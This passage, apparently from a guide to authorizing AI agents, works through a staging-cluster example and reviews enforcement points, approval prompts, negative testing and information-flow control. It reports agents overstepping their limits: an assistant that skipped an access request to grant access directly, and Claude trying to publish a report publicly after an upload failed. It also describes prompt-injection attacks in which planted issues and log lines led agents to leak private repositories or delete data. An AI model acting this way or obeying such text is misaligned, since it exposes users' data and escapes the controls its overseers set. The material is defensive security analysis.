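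A RAR object or a PAuth slice works best at the second stage, when the agent can describe the repair precisely. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a standard way for a server to report that a RAR grant is insufficient and for the application to correct this. An agent that needed more than its first permission allowed could then request the next one without custom code for each server.

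The permissions the agent needs also depend on which repair it chooses. Suppose the logs show that checkout's password has expired. The agent could read the new password and install it, or it could start the company's password rotation job, which never shows the password to the agent. MiniScope would find the smallest set of scopes for the first plan, but that set would still include reading secrets. Zhou and Zhang want the agent to look first for an adequate plan π that needs nothing beyond its current grant G:

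Needs(π) ⊆ G

If there is no such plan, the agent can request more access or offer a more limited result. Sometimes neither of two plans is clearly safer. For example, one may require access to sensitive data inside the company, while the other sends less sensitive data to an outside service.

Some investigations can't remain read-only, because the agent may need to turn on detailed logging or send a test order to checkout to reproduce the fault. The company could include a few easily reversed changes in the first stage, such as turning on detailed logging for ten minutes. The agent should stop and ask Dana before sending a test order, which might charge a card or reserve stock.

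## Checking, approving and testing actions

A permission for one restart has no effect unless a program checks each request against it and refuses those that don't match. The place where this check happens is called an enforcement point. Dana's company could put one in the application that runs the agent, at a gateway between the agent and the services it uses, or in the service that carries out the operation. The location determines what information the check can use and which requests never reach it.

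### Where a check can sit

A check inside the application, such as SkillGuard's, runs after the model proposes a tool call and before the application sends it. It has access to Dana's instruction, the agent's earlier steps and the call's arguments, so it can block a deletion because she asked only for a restart. But it covers only the calls that the application itself makes. If the agent starts a script, the script can send its own requests, and the check may be able to inspect only the command that started the script.

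A gateway is a separate program that the agent's calls are supposed to pass through, such as the MCP server in front of the staging cluster. It receives the token, tool name and arguments, which are enough to apply the intersection rule, but it normally doesn't receive Dana's sentence or the log lines that led to the call. It also can't check requests that go straight to Kubernetes.

The Kubernetes API server receives every request to the cluster's API, including those from scripts, but often has information only about the account, the verb and the object. A check there also doesn't cover every way to destroy the data. If orders-db is on a cloud provider's disk, anyone with the right credential can delete the disk through the provider's API, which bypasses Kubernetes.

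Surapani and colleagues distinguish six locations for checks. They find that checks nearer the resource and further from the model are harder to bypass but have less context.

Suppose an attacker has planted a line in checkout's logs that says orders-db is corrupt and that deleting it will fix the fault. The agent follows the line and tries to delete the volume. Each cell gives the likely outcome if that check were the only one:

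| How the agent sends the deletion | In the application | At the gateway | In Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The `delete_volume` tool | Refused, because the task doesn't call for it | Refused, because the token lacks the scope | Allowed, if the gateway's account can delete volumes |
| A shell command with the agent's own Kubernetes credential | Refused, if the check recognizes the command | Never arrives | Refused, because the agent's role omits deletion |
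| A script with an administrator's credential from a file | Probably missed | Never arrives | Allowed |
| A script that calls the cloud provider, with a credential from a file | Probably missed | Never arrives | Never arrives |

In the first row, Kubernetes would allow the deletion because the gateway also works for the storage team. If the gateway used a separate account for Dana's job, Kubernetes would also refuse it. For the other rows, the company can add a network rule that lets the agent's machine connect only to the gateway. It should also remove the stray credentials, since the network rule may have a gap.

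### Complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object, not only the first. Standing approvals can let some actions skip a check. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, the user's permission rules apply before a classifier reviews a call, so a rule that allows every Python command would let any Python program bypass the classifier. Auto mode therefore sets such broad rules aside, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

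Checking everything also takes time. Surapani and colleagues estimate that a simple permission lookup takes microseconds, but reasoning about a task's scope and the origin of each argument may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds per check, 300 calls would add half a minute to a session. A company could save time by reusing earlier decisions, but a stored approval can become wrong when someone changes Dana's permissions or the tool's behavior. Surapani and colleagues suggest a quick check for familiar, low-risk calls and a full evaluation for the rest. An attacker could then try to overload the full evaluation with borderline calls.

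### Policy engines

If the gateway and the application each contain their own rules, the two sets can become inconsistent. A policy engine avoids this by keeping the rules in one place. The enforcement point sends the engine a description of the request and enforces the decision the engine returns.

Two widely used engines are Open Policy Agent, whose rules are in a language called Rego, and Cedar, which AWS developed and released as open source. In Cedar, the policy for Dana's company might include:

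```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"ops-agent",
  action == Action::"restart",
  resource == Service::"checkout"
) when { context.environment == "staging" };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"deleteVolume",
  resource
) unless { context has team && context.team == "storage" };
```

Cedar refuses any request that no `permit` rule covers, and a `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. The `forbid` rule needs the `context has team` check because Cedar skips any rule that causes an error. Without the check, Cedar would skip the `forbid` rule when a request has no team, and a broad `permit` elsewhere could then allow the deletion. Open Policy Agent can return structured data as well as yes or no, so its result could be "allow this after Dana approves".

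The gateway has to refuse a request if the engine denies it or doesn't respond, because neither engine blocks anything itself. NIST points to AuthZEN, a specification for a standard interface between applications and such engines, which would let a company change engines without rewriting every enforcement point.

The decision is only as reliable as the facts in the request, so the gateway should take `context.team` from the verified token, not from the model. Surapani and colleagues include this problem in a checklist for new deployments, where they ask whether any authorization depends on the model being truthful about its intent.

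### Which actions need a person's approval

Surapani and colleagues would allow low-risk reads with logging, but require the owner's approval for external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments. By that standard, Dana's agent could read logs freely but would need her approval to deploy a fix to production. The restart needs no second approval because she asked for it. The system should refuse outright to delete orders-db, rather than ask her to approve the deletion.

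A company may want to stop requiring approval for some actions as it gains experience with an agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends doing this for one class of action at a time, because hundreds of clean restarts don't show whether the agent can safely replace credentials. It found no measurements supporting one practitioner's proposal to drop approval once reviewers accept about 95% of actions unchanged. A high approval rate may reflect an inattentive reviewer, so the company should check how the approved actions turned out.

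### What the prompt has to show

"Allow this action?" doesn't tell Dana what authority she is lending. Surapani and colleagues want a prompt to show the operation, its target and arguments, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced the request and the permission it uses. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make these decisions, adds that a prompt should show whether the action can be undone. For the test order that Dana's agent may want to send, the prompt could contain:

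| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Operation | Send one order to checkout in staging |
| Arguments | One unit of product 4417, paid with the company's test card |
| What led to it | An error in checkout's log at 14:32 |
| Effects | Reserves stock and may charge the card |
| Reversal | Stock can be released; a charge needs a refund |
| Choices | Approve once, change the order, or refuse |

Application code should copy the operation and arguments from the actual call into the approval request. If the model wrote the description, a misled agent could present a deletion as routine cleanup.

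Shell commands are harder to describe because their text may not reveal their effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some had both problems). For example, a prompt to approve `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

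Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tackle this with Caper, a system that runs a command before deciding whether to allow it. Their example is `make clean && make`, which deletes temporary build files in one project but source code in another, because each project defines `clean` differently. Caper works as follows:

1. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated environment with no outside network access.
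2. It runs the command there and records the files it changes, the secrets it reads and the connections it attempts.
3. A separate model compares a short report of these effects with the user's task.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

The researchers compared Caper with six existing systems on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of coding requests that can lead to harm. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with the others. They also built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of the other systems. Each of these tasks also had a harmless version with the same request and command, and Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions.

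Caper can undo only changes made inside its container. It couldn't restore a real volume that an agent deleted as a test in staging, so an operations agent would benefit from Caper mostly when editing and testing code.

A refusal also has to cover other ways of doing the same thing. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. If Dana refuses a test order, the agent shouldn't be able to send one through a script, and only a check built into checkout itself reliably prevents that.

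### How carefully people review prompts

People approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. About 17% refused when the dangerous command came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

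Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the total only to 89.6%. Anthropic published these figures to support making auto mode the default, and the testers might have been more careful on their own systems. But the drop over a session is a good reason to keep prompts rare. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

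In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task, and 35.3% of these participants allowed the permanent deletion of an old timesheet. These participants did better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they saw few prompts, each written in plain language, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

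Yan expected that people might do better by setting rules in advance. A second group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left those decisions to the moment when people are most inclined to click "allow". They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The share of excessive actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower in this group than among people who were asked about every action. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, which weakens the comparison.

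Small studies suggest that many users have stopped reading permission prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants reported using "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read them carefully. NIST compares the problem to attacks that send someone repeated login prompts until they approve one. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found that five commercial agents tended to offer either frequent prompts or automatic review that users could barely inspect or control.

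*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask for approval less often, some only when an action would leave a sandbox and others once for a whole plan. Users seem to pay more attention to plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them, though some of those rejections are surely about the approach rather than its safety. Approving a plan protects orders-db only if an enforcement point compares each later call with the plan.

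### Proving that Dana gave the approval

An agent that controls Dana's browser could click "Approve" itself. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product developer Vivek Vuppala describes a test of an assistant that was supposed to file access requests. When a tester mentioned a deadline and an absent owner, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access directly. An agent that skips a step to finish a task might also approve its own request if it could.

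Vuppala accepts an ordinary login session as proof for routine requests, but for riskier ones wants proof the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey. The service that carries out the action should read the details from the approval record, never from the agent. Otherwise, the agent could get approval to delete an old volume and then submit the name orders-db instead.

A request for more scope doesn't prove that the user is present. Suppose Dana grants `checkout.restart` at 9 a.m. and goes home at 5 p.m. At 6 p.m. the permission may still be valid, but it doesn't show whether she is watching. If the agent's token lacks a scope, the application can request a wider one, and the authorization server may issue it from her existing session without showing her anything. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) distinguishes step-up *authorization*, which checks whether the client may do something, from step-up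 *authentication*, which checks how recently and how strongly the user proved her identity. An agent that responds to an old login by requesting more scopes may therefore gain permissions when nobody is present.

An OAuth extension, RFC 9470, covers the second question. If a login is too old, a service can return a 401 with the maximum age it accepts. WorkOS points out that the MCP authorization specification doesn't include this extension. MCP does let a server pause a call and send the user to a web page, but the server has to verify who opens the page. Otherwise, an attacker could start an approval and trick Dana into completing it.

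WorkOS recommends a short-lived approval that works once. For an approved deletion, the server would require all of the following:

- the approver is the user named in the verified token;
- a hash of the call's arguments matches the hash in the approval, so the agent can't substitute another volume;
- the approver logged in again for this request;
- nobody has used the approval before.

### Making permitted mistakes reversible

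Some harmful actions will pass every check, because Dana can approve the wrong volume and a policy can contain an error. The company can reduce the damage by delaying when a change becomes permanent.

Staged changes can be checked before they take effect. Abdelwahab explains that users of Railway's dashboard can collect several changes, review how they differ from the current setup, and discard individual ones before deploying the rest. For Dana's agent, the permission to prepare a change should be separate from the permission to deploy it. If one credential covers both, the agent can approve its own draft.

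Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake, but the delay has to apply to every way of deleting data. Railway's 48-hour window once covered deletions made through its dashboard but not those made through the API that PocketOS's agent used. The agent also shouldn't be able to shorten the delay or empty the trash. In Kubernetes, an administrator can give a volume the reclaim policy `Retain`, which keeps the underlying storage when someone deletes the claim to it. An agent that could change this setting, or delete the disk through the cloud provider, could still destroy the data.

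Backups help when the data itself is damaged, for example when an agent overwrites every order with a zero. They should be in a separate account that neither the agent nor Dana's everyday login can access. The backup program needs permission to add copies but not to delete old ones. Somebody should also practice restoring the backups. If the company makes a copy every six hours, it can still lose up to six hours of orders.

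Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking access can't recall information that a recipient already has. An agent that sends checkout's password to an outsider does permanent damage even if every volume can be restored, so reads of secrets must be refused outright, before they happen.

### Testing what the agent cannot do

A trial in which the agent restarts checkout successfully shows that its permissions are sufficient, but not that they are narrow. For that, the company needs negative tests, which attempt forbidden operations and should fail. Querying a role helps, but the query covers only one system and may not use the credential that the agent really holds. A fuller procedure would be:

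1. List every forbidden operation, including indirect ones such as patching checkout to mount a secret.
2. Make a disposable copy of staging and a stand-in for production, with the same roles, gateway and policies but worthless data.
3. Run the tests from the agent's own machine, with the credential it normally receives. Search its files for other credentials and test those too.
4. Have a script send the requests, since a model might decline to try.
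5. Try each operation through the agent's tools, through the shell and directly through the service's API.
6. Record which check refused the request, whether anything changed, and whether the log names both Dana and the agent.
7. Turn off the check that refused and try again. Otherwise, a working first check can hide a broken second one.
8. Try the permitted operations as well, and count any that the system wrongly refuses.

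Kubernetes can safely test its own check with a dry run, which goes through authorization and admission control but doesn't save the result:

```
kubectl delete pvc orders-db --namespace staging --dry-run=server
```

A 403 reply usually means that a check refused the operation, while a 401 means that the test never reached the permission check. A 404 means that the agent would have been allowed to delete a volume with that name, because Kubernetes checks permissions before it looks for the volume.

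The results might look like this:

| Forbidden request | First result | With that check turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Delete orders-db with `delete_volume` | Refused by the application | Refused by the gateway |
| Restart checkout in production with a tool | Refused by the gateway | Refused by Kubernetes |
| Delete orders-db from the shell | Refused by Kubernetes | No other check |
| Patch checkout to mount a secret | Succeeds | No check refused it |

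The company has to close the gap in the last row before the agent starts work. Vuppala's tests simulate a timeout in which the service saves a request but its reply never reaches the agent. The agent then retries, and the tester confirms that only one request exists. Dana's company could run the same test on a permission for a single restart. It should also cancel a task halfway through and confirm that the next call fails.

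### Counting harm that is still possible

Companies may be tempted to judge an agent by how often it has caused harm. If the chance of harm in each run is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without harm is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that deletes something in one run out of a hundred has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without an incident. The risk rises if an attacker plants instructions that none of the trials contained.

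Zhou and Zhang therefore want tests to cover unused permissions and unauthorized effects that remain possible, as well as what the agent did. They require every effect that the controls allow to be within the approved policy. The effects that violate this are

excess = effects the controls allow \ effects the policy permits

If Dana's policy permits one restart and reading checkout's logs, three of the designs from earlier sections leave different amounts of excess:

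| Effect that Dana didn't authorize | Role alone | Role plus a policy limiting patches | Two narrow tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart checkout repeatedly | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Read other services' logs | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
| Run a different program in checkout | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| Reduce checkout to zero pods | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read secrets through new pods | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
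| Erase orders-db's files through new pods | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 1 |

All three designs would show no harm in a trial where the agent read the logs and restarted checkout once. The totals are only a rough guide, since erasing orders-db is far worse than reading another service's logs. The company should therefore test the most damaging effects first, and repeat the tests whenever someone changes a role, tool, policy or credential. A new model doesn't add permissions, but it may find a route the testers didn't list.

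## Harmful actions that a valid delegated token allows

Suppose Dana's company has set everything up correctly. The agent has its own identity, a role that allows two operations, reviewed skills, and a 15-minute token that names both Dana and `ops-agent`. The agent can still do harm with the permissions it has. Text written by a stranger can steer it, it can misunderstand the task, and it can combine harmless operations into a harmful result.

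### A stranger's instruction under Dana's token

Checkout's logs contain text from people outside the company. If staging replays copies of real orders, and checkout logs the delivery note of any order it can't process, a customer can put a sentence into the logs by typing it in an order form.

If that sentence contains an instruction to restart the service and the model follows it, the MCP server receives a call to `restart_checkout` with a valid token. The signature, audience and expiry time are correct, `sub` is Dana, `act` is `ops-agent`, and the scope covers restarts. A call for a restart that Dana wanted would have the same kind of token and the same arguments. The server can't distinguish the two calls because neither the token nor the call records which text led the model to act.

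Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way to bypass authorization and a variant of the confused deputy problem. Dana authorized the agent to read the logs, but not to take instructions from them. To detect the difference, a system must track who delegated authority to whom, where each piece of text came from, and what that text may influence. A delegated token contains only the first of these.

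On this view, the possible damage depends on what the agent is permitted to do when it reads the text, not on how crude or clever the text is. A customer who misleads Dana's agent can cause only an unwanted restart in staging.

Filters, markers around outside text and better training all make models less likely to obey planted instructions. Surapani and colleagues accept a failure rate of a few percent for text quality but not for irreversible actions, because an attacker can keep trying. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, cites a test of 272,000 attacks in which all 13 leading models sometimes followed planted instructions, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who makes 140 independent attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

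### The GitHub and Supabase demonstrations

In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), two researchers demonstrated such an attack on GitHub. Their test user had several private repositories and a public one, where anyone could report a problem by opening an "issue". The researchers opened an issue that contained instructions for an agent. The user then asked Claude Desktop, which had access to the account through GitHub's MCP server, to look at the public repository's issues. The agent followed the planted instructions, fetching information from the private repositories and publishing it in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could read. The information included the name of a private project and the user's salary and plans to move abroad.

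Invariant Labs found no bug in GitHub's server and concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reported that everything had worked as designed. Invariant Labs proposed narrower access and a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session.

In August, GitHub (2025) responded by scanning tool calls that involve public repositories and blocking those that contain an exposed secret, such as an access token. It acknowledged that the scan doesn't stop leaks of other data, which would include a salary. In December, GitHub (2025) announced that its server now removes invisible characters and other hidden text before the model receives an issue. It also added an optional "lockdown mode", which withholds from the model content in public repositories written by people who don't have permission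 to change the code.

Lockdown mode would have stopped the demonstration, since the attacker was an outsider. But an agent that sorts bug reports from the public can't use it, because its job is to read those reports. Dana has the same problem. The company could remove customers' text from the logs, but that could hide the cause of a checkout failure, such as an odd delivery note.

A similar attack worked in July 2026 against GitHub's Agentic Workflows, in which an agent responds to issues without a person's approval. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the security company Noma tested the attack on its own repositories. It opened an issue in a public repository, and the agent posted a file from a private one as a public comment. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into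 Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), GitHub designed the feature with prompt injection in mind, and its guidance calls for minimal permissions. This workflow, however, could read other repositories in the organization and post public comments.

In both GitHub cases, a token that covered only the public repository would have prevented the leak. But that token wouldn't suit a developer who wants an agent to check whether a publicly reported bug also affects private code. The agent needs to read the private repository and may have good reason to comment in the public one, so a token correctly scoped for this task would permit the same leak.

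*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a comparable demonstration from the same year involving the database company Supabase. A developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains an attacker's instructions. The agent used the `service_role` role, which bypasses the rules that control access to individual rows. Supabase objected in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that the database had enforced those rules throughout and that nobody had reported a real customer leak. The two accounts are compatible because the rules exempt that role.

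Supabase also said it had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow embedded commands, and had experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. The company now advises customers never to connect an agent directly to production data.

### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent can also do damage because it misunderstands its task. Dana wants to know why checkout is failing, and she has asked the agent to restart it. The agent has permission to do so, but if it restarts checkout before investigating, Kubernetes replaces the failing pods, and their logs are lost unless the company keeps copies elsewhere. Checkout may then run for another hour and fail again.

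Some security vendors and researchers want systems to authorize by intent, which means checking an action's purpose as well as the action itself. Help Net Security's *Securing agentic AI with intent-based permissions* points out that ordinary permission systems can't distinguish routine cleanup from an unwanted deletion. The article proposes permissions that would let an agent read customers' personal data to resolve a support ticket but not to train a model. Apelblat, who runs a company that sells identity security for agents, proposes in *The role of intent in securing AI agents* that permissions activate only when an agent's declared intent and its circumstances match approved limits. But the agent's declaration is weak evidence, because an agent that has misunderstood its task will declare the wrong purpose.

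A more detailed design, by Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, starts from the user's message. It distinguishes three things that people might call intent:

| Kind of intent | Meaning | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed | The request as the user wrote it | Find out why checkout is failing in staging and restart it |
| Inferred | A classifier's interpretation of the request | Read logs and restart services in staging |
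| Authorized | The part of that interpretation that existing policy allows | Read checkout's logs and restart checkout |

A gateway records the result in a short-lived certificate, then hides tools that the certificate doesn't cover and checks the arguments of each call. If a user asks for a new entry for 23.50, the gateway rejects a call that creates one for 2350. Text in attachments and tool results can't change the certificate. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one she approves, the first certificate covers only finding and showing the records. The gateway issues a second certificate for the deletion after she chooses a record.

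The certificate can only narrow existing permissions, even if the classifier is wrong. In Dana's case, the classifier interpreted her request too broadly, but the agent's role didn't include the extra permissions. A broader role would have allowed them. Limiting the agent to what Dana asked for therefore depends on inferring her intent correctly, which is the main objection to the approach.

Zhu and Wang's results support the objection. With reference certificates, their measure of unsafe exposure fell from 1 to 0. When real models took part in the whole process, the agents completed no unsafe actions, but the gateway still accepted unsafe requests as drafts at rates of 9% to 27%. An extra processing step removed those drafts but substantially impaired legitimate work. The researchers call certificate precision the main remaining bottleneck.

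Other designs are meant to rely less on interpreting one sentence. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) treats the user's request as untrusted and compares it with a profile based on company policy, the agent's role and its developer's configuration. An administrator could review such a profile beforehand, but one for `ops-agent` would have to cover every restart the agent might need to perform. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) suggests acting only on high-confidence predictions and leaving the rest to the user, but this doesn't catch wrong predictions made with high confidence.

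In Muruaga's system, whoever starts the session declares its objective in advance, together with the permitted actions and resources. The system checks every action against this declaration, but even an accurate declaration can't be used to distinguish a harmful action from a legitimate one if it covers both. In one set of tests, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded, and in 14 of them the attacker's action was of the same kind as one the task required.

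None of these systems would necessarily stop Dana's agent from restarting checkout too early, because the restart serves the purpose she stated. A rule that allows a restart only after the agent has read the logs could stop it. Zhou and Zhang describe VIGIL, a system that checks such ordering requirements across a series of tool calls.

### When allowed actions add up

If Dana also lets the agent post updates on the company's public status page, it can publish customers' addresses that it reads in the logs. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Dana's agent already had the first two, and access to the status page adds the third.

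A check that considers each call separately can't express "you may do either of these, but not both". Muruaga's system, the Agentic Principal Chain, can. A gateway outside the model keeps a record of the kinds of action the agent has taken in the session, and an administrator lists pairs that must not occur together. If A is the set of allowed kinds, H the set already used and X the set of prohibited pairs, an action of kind a passes this check only if

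a ∈ A and {h, a} ∉ X for every h in H

If reading logs and posting publicly form a prohibited pair, an agent that has done one can't do the other. For leaks that take more steps, the administrator can prohibit an ordered sequence, such as reading a private file, copying it into a shared document and then sending that document to a colleague.

The system also limits totals. A session has ceilings on matters such as irreversible effects and "blast radius", an estimate of how much damage its actions could do altogether. An action passes only if

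amount already used + cost of this action ≤ ceiling

If each restart counts as 0.4 toward a ceiling of 1, the agent can restart checkout twice but not three times. *ToolFence* (2026) also uses call budgets. In addition, it rejects a call if a sensitive value, such as a payment recipient, doesn't match one the user authorized, regardless of the tool output.

Muruaga proves that the pair rules prevent every forbidden result if each such result requires the agent to take both actions of at least one pair in X, X stays fixed during the session, and the gateway checks actions one at a time. When the agent attempts the second action of a pair, the first is already in H, so the gateway refuses.

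Muruaga tested the system on two benchmarks of planted instructions, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. For AgentDojo, he inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker had complete control of the model. The success of an attack therefore didn't depend on the model's willingness to cooperate:

| Attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
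| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: stealing data, with one prohibited pair missing | 100% | 39.9% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo: sending data out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulating data | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Most of the protection against leaks came from the pair and sequence rules, while the reductions in destruction and manipulation came from the check on declared intent. Most of the direct harm on InjecAgent remained because it required only one action, which was within the agent's scope.

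The second row shows how much depends on the list. An administrator who forgets one pair may leave a large gap, and nothing in the system reveals the omission. The lists were short, with three to nine pairs and up to eight longer sequences per domain. The checks took less than a millisecond, but they reduced the number of tasks that agents completed. Across 949 combinations of task and attack, the completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions. An attacker can also avoid detection by splitting a leak between two sessions, because each session starts with an empty record.

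Muruaga also ran Progent's argument checks on AgentDojo with handwritten policies. These checks also stopped every attack, and nearly the same number of tasks were completed, so the AgentDojo results don't show that a session record is necessary. Tight limits on arguments, such as a list of approved recipients, can prevent many of the same leaks. Pair rules are more useful when nobody can list the acceptable arguments in advance, as with the wording of a status update.

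But pair rules consider only kinds of action. After reading the logs, the agent couldn't post even "Checkout is back", which contains nothing private.

### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control instead labels each piece of data, carries the labels along as programs process the data, and compares them with a tool's policy before the tool runs. *SPA* (2026) describes two kinds of label. Confidentiality labels record how sensitive information is, so that it doesn't reach people who aren't allowed to see it. Integrity labels record how trustworthy information is, so that untrusted text doesn't control an action that requires a trusted source.

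In *APPA* (2026), a label (R, t) consists of the set R of people who may read the data and a level of trust t. When data with two labels combine, the result takes the stricter part of each:

(R₁, t₁) combined with (R₂, t₂) gives (R₁ ∩ R₂, the lower of t₁ and t₂)

For Dana's job, the labels might be:

| Data | Who may read it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's request | Everyone in the company | Trusted |
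| Checkout's logs | The staging team | Suspicious |
| Anything the model writes after reading both | The staging team | Suspicious |

The status page is public, so the system blocks posts containing anything from the last row. If a restart requires trusted input, the system also blocks any restart prompted by the logs. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) runs its confidentiality check in ordinary code before every call that sends data out, so the check works even when an attacker has manipulated the model.

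A strict system would also refuse the restart that Dana requested, since the agent has read the logs by then. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that nobody can yet track precisely which inputs affected which part of a model's output. The system therefore has to assume that every input affected every part. As a session continues, everything ends up with the strictest labels, a problem known as label explosion.

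One answer is to keep suspicious text away from the model that makes the plan. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) names two systems that do this, CaMeL and Fides. With CaMeL, Dana's job might go like this:

1. A planning model receives Dana's sentence, but not the logs. It writes a short program that reads the logs, extracts the cause of the failure, restarts checkout and reports to Dana.
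2. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.
3. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the logs and returns a cause.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the origin of the arguments against the policy.

The decision to restart checkout comes from Dana's sentence, so it is trusted. A planted line can make the second model return a false cause, but it can't add a step to the program.

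The fixed program also limits Dana's agent, which has to investigate. If checkout's logs point to the cache, the agent can't read the cache's logs unless the planning model anticipated that step. Fides is more flexible because it can keep suspicious results hidden in variables and reveal selected ones to the planning model, whose labels then become stricter. Restricting the second model's answers doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhou and Zhang point out that a "yes" or "no" can still determine whether confidential data leaves a company. Similarly, if the second model answers only whether checkout needs another restart, text in the logs can still determine whether the program restarts it.

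Practical systems therefore need exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two established ones. Declassification releases specified sensitive information, and endorsement lets a system treat selected suspicious data as trusted for a particular purpose. Dana's company could declassify the cause of a failure if it matches an entry on a fixed list, such as "disk full", without ever releasing the log text. Dana could endorse a second restart after reading the agent's reasons. A mistake in any exception can leak data or let an attacker in, so somebody has to choose the exceptions carefully.

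The methods give different results on Dana's job, assuming that the check on single calls doesn't inspect the text of a post and that the labels work as in CaMeL:

| What the agent tries to do | Check on each call alone | Prohibited pair | Information-flow control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post a customer's address from the logs | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Post a fixed message, "Checkout is back", after reading the logs | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
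| Restart checkout because a log line asks for it | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Restart checkout before reading the logs | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

### Limits on what an agent may learn

Labels control who may receive a piece of information, but not what somebody can work out from several pieces. For example, an agent may be allowed to tell a manager a team's total payroll but not any individual's salary. If the manager asks for the total before and after one person leaves, both answers are allowed, and the difference between them is that person's salary.

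Surapani and colleagues compare this to a long-known problem with statistical databases, where a series of permitted queries can reveal a protected record. The usual defenses, such as auditing queries and adding random noise to answers, don't transfer directly. An agent combines information from emails, calendars, tickets and logs by reasoning in ordinary language, and its usefulness depends on doing so.

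Their review of 89 sources rates ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements for authorizing agents. Six of the requirements have at least one family with substantial or complete coverage. The seventh is limiting the combined use of information to what the task needs. The review rates information-flow control and records of origin as covering it partially, and the other eight families as not covering it at all. The review also examines three ways to deploy agents, including MCP with OAuth and Amazon's Bedrock Agents, and finds no such limit in any of them. It therefore counts these limits and enforcement at the moment of each call among the main unresolved gaps.

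Muruaga's rules cover part of this gap, but a rule prohibiting a pair of actions wouldn't stop the manager, because the agent performs the same kind of action both times. A limit of one payroll question would block the manager's second question, but it would also block every harmless second question. To refuse only the harmful ones, a system would have to work out what the two answers reveal together and compare that with what the task requires. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that does this.

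## Delegation through several agents and over time

Suppose `ops-agent` hands the log analysis in Dana's request to a second agent, `log-agent`. To identify an unfamiliar error, `log-agent` sends a few log lines to an outside company's service that matches error messages with known faults. Dana approved a request to `ops-agent`, and she may not know that the second agent or the outside service exists.

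### Forwarding the token

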